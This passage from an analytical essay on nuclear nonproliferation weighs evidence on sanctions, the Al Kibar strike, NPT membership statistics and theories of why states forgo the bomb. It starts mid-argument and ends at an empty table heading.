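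The theory also predicts that sanctions should stop a program that is already running when they come as a surprise. South Korea and Taiwan had started their programs before the sanctions laws existed, and both backed down under American pressure. Iraq and, for a time, Iran gave way after many countries joined in and made the sanctions harsher than either government had expected.

One objection is that countries with American troops on their soil are also under American protection and have less need for a bomb. Many of them had the same protection before the 1970s, which partly answers the objection. The effect of the laws is harder to separate from that of other changes in that decade. The treaty entered into force in 1970, and the main exporters of nuclear technology began to coordinate their controls a few years later. Miller replies that Libya, Pakistan, South Korea and South Africa all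 started programs between 1970 and 1976, when the treaty was in force but the sanctions laws had not yet been passed. He adds that export controls should have hindered every country, but no country firmly aligned with the United States has started a program since the late 1970s. In his statistics, treaty membership and dependence on the United States each reduce the odds that a country seeks the bomb.

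Those six years are a short test, and Miller accepts that the treaty's own effect is hard to isolate. He also accepts Julia Macdonald's criticism that he has little evidence from inside the governments concerned. This lack of evidence is the more serious problem, because a country that never starts a program leaves few records of why it didn't. The pattern he found is striking enough that the threat of sanctions probably explains a good part of it, but any estimate of how many programs the threat prevented is a guess.

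Other research has found sanctions more effective against programs already under way. Jacob (2023) studied Iraq, Taiwan, Libya and Iran and found that sanctions sometimes played a significant part in ending their weapons work, either by limiting resources or by changing the government's motives. Libya is an example of changed motives, since its leaders wanted American oil companies back. In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, Miller (2017) argues that civilian nuclear power has rarely led to weapons because a power program attracts monitoring and makes a country more vulnerable to sanctions.

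None of the four defectors depended much on the United States when it broke the rules, so the threat of US sanctions is weakest against the governments most likely to cheat. The Carnegie Endowment pointed out in 2023 that Washington had not had to punish a partner government for seeking nuclear weapons since India and Pakistan tested theirs in 1998. South Korean politicians now openly discuss acquiring nuclear weapons, and they may doubt that the United States would impose crippling sanctions on an ally it needs against North Korea and China.

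### What bombing achieves

On 6 September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a large building at Al Kibar, in the desert of eastern Syria. Israel did not admit the attack until 2018. American intelligence officials said in 2008 that the building had housed a nearly finished reactor, built with North Korean help and suited to making plutonium. Syria had not declared it, and inspectors had never heard of it. Before the attack, neither Israel nor the United States had told the IAEA what it knew.

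Syria denied that the building was a reactor, cleared away the ruins and put up a new building on the site. It let inspectors visit once, in June 2008. Their samples contained particles of processed uranium that did not match anything Syria had declared. In May 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building had very likely been a reactor. Its Board found Syria in non-compliance the next month and reported it to the Security Council, which took no action.

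Peh and Park list Syria among the cases that the IAEA detected through its own methods. Detecting the particles was impressive laboratory work, but inspectors took the samples nine months after bombs had drawn the world's attention to the site. The Stimson Center more plausibly counts the reactor as undetected until it was destroyed.

The attack on Al Kibar seems to have stopped Syria's program. No inspector has reported evidence that it built another reactor. Civil war broke out in 2011, and the Islamic State later seized the area around the site, so even governments that disliked the raid had reason to be glad the reactor was gone.

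But the conditions were unusually favorable. The program depended on one building and on foreign builders, and Syria had few nuclear engineers who could restart it. The reactor was also secret, so the attack, unlike the raid on Osirak, did not deprive inspectors of a site they could monitor. Iran in 2025, by contrast, had thousands of trained people, several plants, and a finished stockpile in containers small enough to move.

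Even in Syria, the raid had a drawback. Inspectors never learned where the reactor's fuel was or whether Syria had a plant for separating plutonium. The governments that had the evidence could have taken it to the IAEA, as they did with the North Korean waste sites in 1992. Syria might then have refused access, as North Korea had, and started the reactor. Bombing it after that would have risked spreading radioactive material. The North Korean precedent gave Israel some reason not to wait.

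The Stimson Center points out that an attack cannot destroy what scientists know, and that the prospect of one may lead a government to speed up its work on a bomb. Air strikes are most effective against a young program with a single vulnerable plant, but outsiders are least likely to have discovered a program at that stage.

### Certain enough to deter?

A government that is considering a secret program has to weigh roughly this:

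*expected penalty = chance of exposure × chance that others act × harm they can do*

If a government considering defection expects an 80 percent chance of exposure and a 50 percent chance that other states will then punish it, its overall chance of punishment is 40 percent. Better inspection can raise only the chance of exposure.

The chance of exposure seems fairly high. No government is known to have built a bomb in secret while an undisputed member of the treaty, though an undiscovered program would not be counted. The response to exposure has been far less predictable. Libya confessed to two decades of violations and received a commendation. North Korea broke its safeguards agreement and was promised two reactors. Iraq suffered most, but it was disarmed after a war over Kuwait, and the 2003 invasion came after its nuclear program had ended.

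What happened to each state has depended less on how badly it broke the rules than on who its friends were and how easily others could attack it. The risk of punishment has probably been high enough to deter governments that depend on American trade and protection, but it has not deterred isolated governments that badly wanted a weapon. North Korea's experience suggests to them that the dangerous period ends once they have one.

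Harsher penalties alone would not fix this. In *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, a 2019 paper for the Washington research institute CNAS, Miller points out that a threat works only if a government can avoid the penalty by holding back. He argues that the United States punished all four countries after they had accepted limits. Sanctions on Iraq stayed in place after it had dismantled its program. Washington abandoned the 1994 deal with North Korea, helped overthrow Qaddafi, and reimposed sanctions on Iran in 2018.

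American officials would answer that Iraq had obstructed inspectors, that North Korea was secretly enriching uranium, and that the war in Libya had nothing to do with its weapons. These answers are reasonable, but they do not cover Iran in 2018, when inspectors were reporting that it had kept to the deal's main limits. A government has little reason to limit its program if it expects sanctions either way.

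## How few states sought the bomb, and whether the treaty is the reason

In March 1963, when four states had nuclear weapons, President John F. Kennedy told reporters that 15 to 25 might have them in the 1970s. Today nine do: the five nuclear-weapon states, Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea. Few states tried to build a bomb, and fewer still tried as members of the treaty. Supporters of the treaty often credit it with keeping the number below Kennedy's forecast, but it is much harder to show that the treaty was the reason.

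### The forecasts of the 1960s

Kennedy was warning more than predicting. He was defending talks on a nuclear test ban, and he described what he feared if such efforts failed. A month earlier his defense secretary, Robert McNamara, had given him a secret study of which countries might come next. As Robichaud recounts in Asterisk, McNamara named eight that might have the bomb by 1973: China, India, Israel, South Africa, Sweden, Australia, Japan and Germany. China and Israel had it by then, India and South Africa got it later, and the other four never did. McNamara's larger mistake was to expect many more countries to follow soon afterwards, as the cost of a bomb fell by 50 to 80 percent.

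Forecasters tended to assume that a government able to build a bomb would build one. Denis Healey, later Britain's defense minister, wrote in 1960 that no country had yet resisted the temptation. The scholar Moeed Yusuf surveyed forecasts made between 1949 and 1964 and found that an overwhelming majority treated further spread as inevitable.

American intelligence was sometimes less gloomy, but its estimates changed with events. A 1949 report gave 1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one within months of the report. In the 1960s the CIA expected only one new nuclear state between 1966 and 1976. A year after India's 1974 test, it listed ten candidates for nuclear weapons. Only Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea have acquired them since that test.

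The gap between the 25 nuclear states Kennedy warned of and the nine that exist today is therefore a poor measure of what the treaty prevented. Some of the other 16 probably never wanted the bomb, and the forecasters had mistaken their ability to build one for an intention to do so.

### Explorers, programs and bombs

To study the spread of nuclear weapons statistically, researchers record how far each country had gone toward building them in each year. In *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation*, Singh and Way (2004) separated three stages, usually called exploring, pursuing and acquiring. They used hazard models, which estimate how likely a country is to move to the next stage in a given year. Jo and Gartzke (2007) recorded only whether a state had a weapons program and whether it possessed weapons.

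In *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, Bleek (2017) compares existing lists of countries that explored or sought nuclear weapons and documents his own. He counts 31 countries that at least explored a weapons program, 17 that launched one and ten that acquired weapons they could deliver. One of the ten, South Africa, later dismantled its bombs. Most of those that only explored the idea, such as Sweden, Switzerland and Australia, did so in the 1950s and 1960s.

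The best-known programs fall into these decades. Many of the dates are approximate.

| Decade | Programs launched | First deliverable weapons |
|---|---|---|
| 1940s | United States, Soviet Union, Britain | United States, Soviet Union |
| 1950s | France, China, Israel | Britain |
| 1960s | India, Taiwan | France, China, Israel |
| 1970s | Libya, South Korea, Pakistan, South Africa | South Africa |
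| 1980s | North Korea, Iraq, Iran | India, Pakistan |
| 1990s | None known | None |
| 2000s | Syria | North Korea |
| Since 2010 | None known | None |

New programs became rare only in the 1990s, twenty years after the treaty took effect. The success rate fell sooner. Seven of the eight programs launched before 1970 produced a bomb, all but Taiwan's, compared with three of the eight launched since then. The later programs mostly belonged to poorer countries with less industry, and exporters had begun to restrict what they sold. Israel bombed nuclear sites in three of those countries. Better inspection may also have contributed to the failures, but the counts do not distinguish its effect from those of the other factors.

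Nuclear weapons have spread slowly. Nine states have them today, the most there have ever been (Our World in Data, 2025). South Africa is the only country to have built its own weapons and then given them up.

### Where the coders disagree

Governments hide weapons programs, so researchers often have to guess when one began or whether it was a weapons program at all. Some add Brazil, Argentina or Yugoslavia to the list of states that pursued a bomb, and others leave them out because their leaders' intentions are unclear. One published summary of Bleek's paper gives a total of 17 programs, and another gives 16.

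The count of nuclear states also depends on how a weapon is defined. Our World in Data's *Country position on nuclear weapons* (2024), which builds on Bleek's work, counts a country as a possessor once it has a nuclear device that it can deliver. By that rule India did not join the list with its 1974 explosion, and Israel belongs on it even though it has never announced a test. The dataset leaves out Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, where Soviet weapons remained after 1991, because those states never had operational control of them.

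The date chosen for the start of a weapons program can also determine whether a state is counted as having begun it before or after joining the treaty. Libya first tried to buy a bomb in 1970, five years before it joined, but began technical work on centrifuges only in the early 1980s. Dating its program from the 1980s instead of 1970 makes Libya a member that broke its promise rather than a country that joined with a program already under way. With fewer than twenty programs in all, a handful of such choices can alter a statistical result.

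### Inside and outside the treaty

Only one of the ten states that acquired nuclear weapons did so after joining the treaty as a non-nuclear-weapon state. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had all tested before the treaty opened for signature. Israel, India and Pakistan never joined. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them before joining in 1991. North Korea joined in 1985, later announced its withdrawal, and tested its first bomb in 2006.

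*North Korea Defied the Theoretical Odds* (2018) notes that, under most theories of proliferation, the country had little chance of getting the bomb because it was poor, ruled through personal loyalty and exposed to preventive attack. Although researchers had overestimated how many states would seek the bomb, they underestimated North Korea's chance of success.

More members sought the bomb than built it. The four defectors and Syria sought it, South Korea and Taiwan had weapons programs when they joined, and some researchers also count Romania and Yugoslavia. Even this generous count is only about one member in twenty. According to the dates in the table, only Iraq, Iran and Syria started their programs after joining.

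### Why the low rate proves little

States that don't want nuclear weapons give up very little by joining the treaty, so one would expect a low rate of cheating even if the treaty had no effect.

Treaty members can be less likely than outsiders to seek a bomb even if the treaty restrains nobody, because states choose whether to join. Statisticians call this a selection problem. Suppose that ten of 100 states want a bomb, and that five of those ten join the treaty along with the other 90 states. If membership restrains nobody and all ten go ahead, five of the 95 members, or about 5 percent, are pursuing a bomb, compared with all five outsiders. Outsiders are then nineteen times as likely as members to be pursuing one.

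*Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes three kinds of state that might join the treaty. Some never wanted the bomb and would have behaved the same way outside the treaty. Others wanted it but joined reluctantly, under pressure from allies or in exchange for civilian technology, and then came under inspection. In the third kind, a later government with nuclear ambitions inherited a commitment that it would not have made and could not easily leave without drawing attention. Only the last two kinds can show any effect of the treaty. But a government that wants a bomb has strong reasons to behave like one that doesn't, so outsiders cannot reliably tell which kind a member is.

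The four defectors show that the treaty also attracted states interested in the bomb. North Korea and Libya joined largely because the Soviet Union required it before supplying reactors. Iran ratified under the shah, and the government that later worked on a weapon came to power in the revolution of 1979. Membership was not enough to stop the work in any of these countries.

The same sorting helps with the screening that Peh and Park value, but a treaty could sort states perfectly without leading any of them to give up a program.

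### Comparing similar countries

Researchers cannot assign treaty membership at random or rerun history since 1970 without the treaty, so they have tried to compare countries that resemble each other. Of 13 quantitative studies in a table that CSIS reproduces, six found that members were less likely to proliferate, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu's *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), the source of that table, is the most serious attempt to deal with selection. They used a number of characteristics to estimate how likely each country was to ratify the treaty. They then matched country-years (one country in one year) inside the treaty with very similar ones outside it, and ran a regression on the matched sample. If two countries had much the same reasons to join and only one did, a difference in their later behavior is better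 evidence of the treaty's effect than a difference between, say, Denmark and Pakistan.

They estimated the probability that a state would be pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year at 6.65 percent outside the treaty and 1.14 percent inside it. Out of 1,000 comparable country-years, that would mean about 67 years of pursuit among outsiders and 11 among members:

*1.14 ÷ 6.65 = 0.17, a reduction of about 83 percent*

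This is a large effect, and CSIS calls it the most credible statistical answer so far. But matching can balance only what researchers can measure, and the most important characteristic here, how much a government wants the bomb, is hard to measure. Two countries may have the same income, rivals and alliances while only one has a leader secretly determined to build a weapon. If that country stays out of the treaty, the other's restraint will look like an effect of membership when the real reason is its leader's lack of interest.

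Fuhrmann and Lupu found that such a hidden factor would have to be quite strong to reverse their finding. But a government's desire for a bomb is surely one of the strongest predictors of whether it will pursue one. A hidden factor could also shrink the effect a great deal without reversing it.

The bias could also make the treaty's effect look smaller than it was. The United States and the Soviet Union pressed hardest for the signatures of countries that might otherwise have built weapons, such as West Germany and South Korea, which would have brought some of the states most tempted to build them into the treaty. Restraint among members may also have given neighbors that had not joined less reason to seek weapons. Comparing members with non-members misses any benefit that both groups shared.

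The treaty's effect is also hard to measure because almost every state has joined. Membership grew from 46 states when the treaty began to 91 by 1975. By the end of the 1990s only Cuba, India, Israel and Pakistan were outside, and three of those four had nuclear weapons. That leaves no group of ordinary non-members to compare with the 180 or so members. The statistical evidence therefore has to come mainly from the treaty's first decades, when inspection was weaker than it is now.

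For the same reason, the 6.65 percent should not be multiplied by the treaty's present membership, which would imply about 12 countries pursuing the bomb at any time if the treaty had never existed. Many members are small or poor states that could not have mounted a serious program, and the estimate comes from a matched sample that may look nothing like them.

### States that joined with a program

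Countries that already had a nuclear weapons program when they joined the treaty are more informative about its effect than those that never wanted one, because researchers can compare their conduct before and after joining.

| State | Before joining | Joined | What happened to the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Program from about 1967 | 1970 | Continued, then stopped under American pressure |
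| South Korea | Program from about 1970 | 1975 | Wound down under American pressure |
| Libya | Attempts to buy a bomb from 1970 | 1975 | Continued until 2003 |
| North Korea | Plutonium reactor begun in 1980 | 1985 | Continued, and produced a bomb |
| South Africa | Six bombs | 1991 | Ended before it joined |
| Argentina | Enrichment work of disputed purpose | 1995 | Opened to full inspection before it joined |
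| Brazil | Enrichment work of disputed purpose | 1998 | Opened to full inspection before it joined |

None of these states clearly ended a weapons program because it joined the treaty. Libya and North Korea continued theirs after joining. Taiwan and South Korea stopped, but American officials were threatening to withhold support that both governments badly needed. South Africa, Argentina and Brazil had already decided to stop before they joined, so joining confirmed their decisions.

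These cases also show how late joiners can distort a statistical test. A dataset records South Africa as pursuing or possessing weapons before it joined the treaty and as doing neither afterward. A simple before-and-after comparison would attribute its disarmament to the treaty, even though South Africa disarmed before joining. Leaving such countries out would avoid the error, but would also remove most of the members known to have wanted a bomb.

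The treaty could still have influenced a government before it joined. A state that dismantles its weapons to be accepted as an ordinary member is responding to the treaty, even though disarming before it joins makes membership seem to have changed nothing. South Africa's government wanted to end its isolation, and joining gave it a recognized way to show that its bombs were gone.

Budjeryn's *The Power of the NPT* uses the disarmament of Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine in the early 1990s to examine whether the treaty contributes to restraint or merely reflects decisions made for other reasons. None of the three qualified as a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty, so each had to give up the nuclear weapons on its territory or stay outside the treaty with India, Israel and Pakistan. Keeping the weapons would therefore have been a visible break with nearly every other country. But the three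 also lacked operational control of the weapons and received economic help and security assurances for giving them up, which might have been reason enough.

### Whether members watch each other

Kaplow instead asks why members keep their promise more at some times than at others. In an early version of the argument, Kaplow (2014) reasons that each government doesn't know whether the others will comply, so it looks at their record. If few states have cheated, it expects few to cheat in future and has less reason to do so itself. Signs of widespread cheating have the opposite effect. He expects the record to matter most where reciprocity is high, meaning that the value of complying depends heavily on whether others comply too.

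His book *Signing Away the Bomb* (2022) tests this on data about nuclear weapons programs among treaty members, and traces the same reasoning in Japan, which repeatedly considered building a bomb. The statistical tests support the argument, showing that members are more likely to comply after years with few violations than when violations are common.

This compares members with other members, so it avoids some of the bias that arises because states choose whether to join. It also helps explain how a treaty with weak enforcement could last. Each year without a defection gives governments slightly more reason not to seek the bomb, even without the use of punishment.

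The argument has its own weaknesses. The treaty's record in any given year is much the same for every member, so the evidence is largely a comparison across a few decades in which many other things were changing. The Cold War ended, exporters tightened their rules, and Congress made American sanctions more automatic. Any of these changes could have both reduced cheating and improved the record. The number of cheats is also small, as it is in every study of the treaty. And Kaplow's result does not show how many states would have sought the bomb without the treaty, because all the states he studies belong to it.

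The theory makes a testable prediction. If governments base their decisions on how other members have behaved, North Korea's success and the dispute over Iran should make further cheating more likely. No other member is known to have started a weapons program since North Korea's first test, which counts mildly against the prediction. But one or two violations among 190 members may be too few to change anyone's expectations.

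### Power and interest

Some scholars credit powerful states and ordinary self-interest for how few countries sought the bomb. Richard Betts, a political scientist at Columbia University, argued in 2000 that if the treaty itself prevented proliferation, someone should be able to name a country that would have sought the bomb without it, and he could think of none.

On this view the treaty mostly records decisions that governments made for other reasons. Many had no use for a bomb, or relied on a powerful ally. Washington and Moscow did not want their clients to have nuclear weapons, and used threats and rewards to get them to sign. Jo and Gartzke's study gives the sceptics some support. It found that members were less likely to start weapons programs but that the treaty had not reduced proliferation in the world as a whole, which is roughly what one would expect if states that did not want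 the bomb were more likely to join.

Betts's test is hard to meet because abandoned ideas leave few records, and because a country might have had several reasons for forgoing the bomb, none decisive alone. But he is right that the treaty's defenders should have better examples. South Korea is about the best available, and American pressure mattered there at least as much as the treaty did.

The effects of pressure and the treaty are hard to separate because each makes the other more useful. American officials could ask an ally to honor a promise that almost every state had made, which was easier than asking it to accept a special restriction. They could also use inspectors' reports to check whether the ally was complying.

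An example with invented numbers shows why the credit is hard to divide. Suppose again that the chance of exposure is 80 percent and the chance of punishment is 50 percent. Suppose also that exposure would fall to 20 percent without inspectors, and punishment to 10 percent if no powerful state cared.

| Situation | Chance of exposure and punishment |
|---|---|
| Inspectors and a powerful state | 80% × 50% = 40% |
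| A powerful state only | 20% × 50% = 10% |
| Inspectors only | 80% × 10% = 8% |
| Neither | 20% × 10% = 2% |

Inspectors and a powerful state together add 38 percentage points to the risk of punishment. Without the inspectors, the increase falls by 30 points, and without the powerful state, it falls by 32. Removing either one eliminates about four-fifths of the increase, so the credit can't be divided into separate shares that add up to one. Sceptics and supporters of the treaty can therefore both be right that restraint would have been much weaker without the factor they emphasize.

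### The treaty's own share

CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* describes two ways supporters think the treaty restrains states. It gives members better information about each other, which makes cheating riskier, and it affects their domestic politics. The inspection record supports the claim about information, with the large exception of Iraq before 1991. It is hard to see much domestic effect in the four defectors, whose leaders faced little opposition at home.

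The evidence is enough to conclude that the treaty made some difference. Fuhrmann and Lupu found that members were much less likely than non-members to seek nuclear weapons, even after adjusting for the most obvious differences between the two groups. No state is known to have produced a nuclear weapon while it was undisputedly subject to the treaty and its safeguards. North Korea's leaders evidently thought membership got in their way, since they chose to leave.

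This evidence is not enough to credit the treaty with the whole 83 percent, much less with the gap between Kennedy's 25 nuclear states and today's nine. Most members probably never needed restraining. The states that most wanted a bomb either stayed outside the treaty or cheated, and those that stopped usually faced pressure from a government they depended on. The treaty probably mattered most to a smaller number of capable, undecided governments, which found it easier to forgo the bomb because their neighbors had made the same promise and were inspected. The number of such governments is unknown, and any precise percentage for the treaty's share would be a guess.

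## Why capable states abstained and defections did not spread

Most of the countries best able to build nuclear weapons did not cheat on the treaty. Sweden, West Germany and Japan had far stronger industries than Iraq, Libya, Iran or North Korea, but did not build the bomb. The four defectors had powerful enemies and mostly lacked an ally they trusted to protect them. This suggests that insecurity was the main cause of defection, but many insecure countries abstained, so researchers have also looked at trade, politics, leaders and norms.

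### Allies that protect and allies that threaten

A powerful ally can make a bomb seem unnecessary by promising protection, and can deter a state from building one by threatening to withdraw its help. The United States did both with South Korea in the 1970s.

In 1970 President Nixon decided to cut American troops in South Korea from about 61,000 to 40,000. President Park Chung-hee had sent soldiers to fight in Vietnam and had expected the Americans to stay in Korea in return. That August his government set up two agencies that later oversaw secret weapons research. American nuclear weapons remained in the country throughout, but they do not seem to have been enough to reassure Park as the troops left.

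American officials discovered the program in late 1974. They warned South Korea that it could lose the financing for a nuclear power plant and access to American reactor technology, which the country badly needed because it was growing fast and had little energy of its own. They also persuaded France to withdraw its help with a reprocessing plant, and promised that the remaining American troops would stay. South Korea joined the treaty in 1975 and gave up the plant. In 1977 President Jimmy Carter ordered the withdrawal of all American ground troops, and South Korean ministers began hinting that their country might need its own nuclear weapons after all. Carter eventually dropped the withdrawal plan.

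Taiwan took longer to stop. It began a weapons program in 1967, three years after China's first nuclear test, and bought a Canadian reactor that could produce at least 10 kg of plutonium a year. The United States blocked its purchase of a West German reprocessing plant, later made it hand over its plutonium, and in 1978 found and closed a secret enrichment project. A decade later Chang Hsien-yi, the deputy head of Taiwan's nuclear institute, defected and revealed new reprocessing work, and Washington forced Taiwan to shut the reactor. Taiwan gave way each time because no other country would protect it. But it kept trying, and American success depended a good deal on informants.

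West Germany was interested in the bomb even though it had perhaps the strongest commitment the United States ever gave an ally, according to a review published by ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security. After news reports in 1956 of deep American troop cuts, West Germany joined France and Italy in a project to develop nuclear weapons. Charles de Gaulle cancelled the project when he returned to power in France in 1958. *Nuclear Politics* (Debs and Monteiro 2016) argues that West Germany stayed non-nuclear because of pressure from Washington, which feared that a German bomb would drag the United States into a war with the Soviet Union. Domestic politics also mattered. Willy Brandt, who wanted better relations with the East, signed the treaty soon after becoming chancellor in 1969.

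More than half of the thirty or so states that have considered nuclear weapons since 1945 were aligned with the United States, so an alliance does not remove the temptation. It is also unclear which kind of protection works. A 2014 statistical study by Dan Reiter, cited by Debs and Monteiro, found that American nuclear weapons on an ally's soil reduced the odds of proliferation but American troops did not, while the South Korean record suggests the opposite.

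### Controls on supply

The political scientist Eliza Gheorghe describes a free market for nuclear technology in the 1950s, in which exporters competed intensely. That competition played a key role in India's program, and by the 1970s other countries looked likely to follow. After India's test in 1974, the main exporters drew up a "trigger list" of goods they would sell only under IAEA inspection, so that a government that wanted a bomb might be unable to buy the plants to make one.

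Libya is probably the best case for this explanation, since it had the money and had ordered centrifuges but never obtained their rotating parts. South Korea and Taiwan also lost their reprocessing plants when foreign suppliers pulled out.

Debs and Monteiro doubt that controls on supply explain much of the overall pattern of proliferation. They argue that even a few nuclear weapons improve a state's chances of survival so much that making them harder to get will rarely deter a government that really wants them. Several of today's nuclear states faced such controls and found other suppliers or did the work themselves. Nuclear weapons also spread more slowly after the Cold War, though it isn't clear that the technology became scarcer, since Khan was selling centrifuges. These are good objections to treating supply as the main cause. But a program that takes twenty years instead of five gives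 allies and enemies much more time to stop it, and the government more time to change its mind.

### Open economies

Etel Solingen's *Nuclear Logics* (2007) links nuclear choices to how leaders stay in power. Leaders who depend on exports and foreign investment have much to lose from a weapons program, because it can isolate their country and unsettle the region. Leaders who favor closed economies and military strength have less to lose. This fits East Asia, where Japan, South Korea and Taiwan grew rich on trade without nuclear weapons, while North Korea cut itself off and built them. It also fits Qaddafi's turn toward foreign investors in 1998, although he kept buying centrifuges for another five years.

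South Korea fits Solingen's theory less well than it first appears, because Park's economy already relied on exports when he started his weapons program. Solingen makes an exception for countries whose closed-off neighbors seek nuclear weapons, and China, which had tested one in 1964, would qualify. But that exception makes security the real explanation. Debs and Monteiro add that many countries with such neighbors never tried to build a bomb. They also point out that the theory does not explain why some closed regimes, such as the Soviet Union and China, succeeded while others, such as Egypt, Iraq and Libya, did not.

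### Leaders and their scientists

Jacques Hymans has offered two explanations. The first, in *The Psychology of Nuclear Proliferation* (2006), concerns leaders he calls "oppositional nationalists", who define their nation against an enemy and are proud of its ability to stand up to that enemy. Fear makes them feel they need a bomb, and pride makes them want to show they can build one. If few states have such leaders, few will decide to build a bomb.

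Australia shows how much a change of leader can matter. John Gorton, prime minister from 1968 to 1971, resisted the treaty and wanted to keep the option of acquiring nuclear weapons. The Labor Party won power in December 1972 and ratified the treaty the next year. Britain was then withdrawing its forces from Southeast Asia and the United States was leaving Vietnam, so Australia had if anything less protection than before, though the new US relationship with China had made the region look somewhat safer. Debs and Monteiro accept that psychology matters but argue that leaders' fears must have some connection to the enemies they actually face.

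In a later book, Hymans argues that programs begun since 1970 have taken so long or failed because of poor management and the political institutions behind it. In Iraq, for example, a personal quarrel helped split the program.

Bad management makes a bomb more expensive and leaves more time for an attack or a change in circumstances. But as Debs and Monteiro note, it does not by itself lead a government to stop. North Korea persisted for the 26 years between starting its reactor and its first test.

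### Sweden and the norm against the bomb

Sweden was among the most advanced countries in nuclear technology in the 1950s. It was officially neutral and worried about a Soviet invasion, and its military leaders wanted nuclear weapons. Opposition within the governing Social Democratic Party, especially from its women's organization, led the government to postpone a decision while research continued. By the time Sweden signed the treaty in 1968, it had given up the idea of acquiring nuclear weapons.

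Maria Rublee, in *Nonproliferation Norms* (2009), argues that the agreements of the 1960s and the norms they spread changed how governments behaved. In Asterisk, Robichaud suggests that the norm against acquiring nuclear weapons may matter more than guarantees, controls or punishment. He links this norm to the taboo against using nuclear weapons, which began with the reports from Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Regional treaties strengthened the norm. All 33 countries of Latin America and the Caribbean eventually joined a 1967 agreement to keep their region free of nuclear weapons, which let each show its neighbors that it was not seeking a bomb.

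Debs and Monteiro instead think Sweden abandoned the bomb because tensions in Europe eased and it realized that the United States would help if the Soviet Union attacked. Both changes happened as the norm was growing, so their effects are hard to separate from the norm's. More generally, Debs and Monteiro argue that much of what Rublee calls persuasion could equally be described as coercion, and that the superpowers promoted the treaty largely to keep West Germany from getting a bomb.

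A norm can influence people even if it began as someone's strategy. Swedish politicians publicly debated whether their country ought to have nuclear weapons, and American protection alone does not explain that debate. The norm seems to matter most in countries that have such debates and already have some protection, unlike Saddam's Iraq, which had neither.

### The need and the chance

Debs and Monteiro try to explain the whole pattern with two conditions. A state has to be willing to build a bomb, and its enemies have to leave it the opportunity:

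*willingness: security gained from the bomb > cost of the program*

*opportunity: cost to enemies of attacking first > harm they expect from the bomb*

Most countries do not meet the first condition, because they face no threat serious enough to justify building a bomb. Brazil is the clearest example. It had plenty of uranium, wanted prestige, and by the 1980s could produce weapon-grade material, but it faced no serious threat and stopped. "Building an atomic bomb here would be stupid," said its navy minister, Maximiano da Fonseca. "We have no threats." In 1991, Brazil and neighboring Argentina set up a joint agency to inspect each other's nuclear plants.

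South Africa built nuclear weapons before giving them up. Debs and Monteiro trace its decision to build them to the mid-1970s, when pro-Soviet governments took power in Angola and Mozambique and South Africa could not rely on American help. By 1989 Cuban troops were leaving Angola and the Cold War was ending. The new president, F.W. de Klerk, ordered the bombs dismantled. He also wanted to end the country's isolation and was preparing to negotiate an end to white rule, so the reduced threat was probably not his only reason.

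The second condition explains why weak states struggle to get a bomb, even though they would gain the most from one. They are the easiest to attack before the bomb is ready. Debs and Monteiro find no case of a weak state without a powerful protector getting one. In theory such a state could hide its program until it had a weapon, but they say this has never happened.

An ally's full protection removes a state's need for a bomb, while partial protection can shield a weapons program from attack without removing the need. Pakistan built its weapons in the 1980s, when the United States was giving it some protection but Pakistani leaders doubted it would last.

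The theory also suggests that a protector should choose how to press an ally according to whether that ally could finish a bomb alone. Threatening to abandon Taiwan worked because Taiwan, with China across the strait, could not have done so. An ally strong enough to finish a bomb alone will not give in to such a threat, so its protector has to offer more protection instead.

This account covers more cases than the others, but it has some difficulty explaining North Korea, which was much weaker than the United States. Debs and Monteiro reply that North Korea could deter an attack because its conventional weapons could do enough damage to South Korea. That is convincing, but "strong" then means something like "able to hurt somebody the attacker cares about", which is easier to recognize after a program has succeeded. The theory is also better at explaining which states get a bomb than which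 states try. If weak, unprotected states cannot succeed, Iraq, Libya and Iran were taking a poor gamble, perhaps because they expected to stay hidden.

### A rule the superpowers enforced together

The theories so far mostly treat each country separately. In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman use a game-theoretic model to explain how one country's restraint depends on others'. They combine two common views of the treaty, as a grand bargain that most states accept willingly and as a cartel in which the United States and the Soviet Union kept a valuable weapon for themselves and a few others.

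Coe and Vaynman argue that each view is incomplete. Most states would rather have no bomb in a world where few others have one, so they comply if they expect the rest to comply. A few want the bomb whatever others do, so the superpowers have to coerce them. Coercion takes substantial resources, and the superpowers can sustain it only if most states comply without it.

Suppose, for illustration, that stopping one determined state takes one unit of effort, and that each superpower will give up after eight units.

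| Situation | Total cost | Cost to each enforcer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 determined states, both superpowers enforce | 10 | 5 | They enforce, and the other states stay calm |
| 10 determined states, one superpower enforces alone | 10 | 10 | It gives up |
| 20 determined states, both superpowers enforce | 20 | 10 | Both give up |

In this example the rule still holds with a few extra determined states, up to a total of 16, but fails completely beyond that. It also fails if either superpower stops helping. The superpowers need each other partly to share the burden, and partly because restraint by only one of them would put its side at a disadvantage, as it would if Washington denied its allies the bomb while Moscow armed its own.

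Until well into the 1960s, according to Coe and Vaynman, each superpower saw advantages in letting selected allies have nuclear weapons. Then France and China became nuclear powers and proved much harder to control. The treaty that followed left both superpowers' arsenals legal while barring nearly every other state from having nuclear weapons, so enforcing it also protected the superpowers' lead. Coe and Vaynman find support for their model in a data set of how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join the treaty or comply with it.

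In *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald 2017), the historian Leopoldo Nuti thinks the article under review exaggerates the role of difficult allies. He argues that Moscow's main concern was always West Germany, and that both superpowers wanted to stabilize Europe once each could destroy the other. He also shows that they opposed nuclear programs selectively. The Soviet Union did not criticize India's test in 1974, partly because India was a useful counterweight to China. The United States set aside its objections to Pakistan's program when it needed Pakistan's help against the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

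These exceptions limit the model but don't refute it. Moscow required both Libya and North Korea to join the treaty before it would supply reactors, even though both were hostile to Washington. That is much easier to explain if the superpowers shared an interest in the rule.

### Testing the explanations on the four defectors

| Explanation | What it predicts for the four | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
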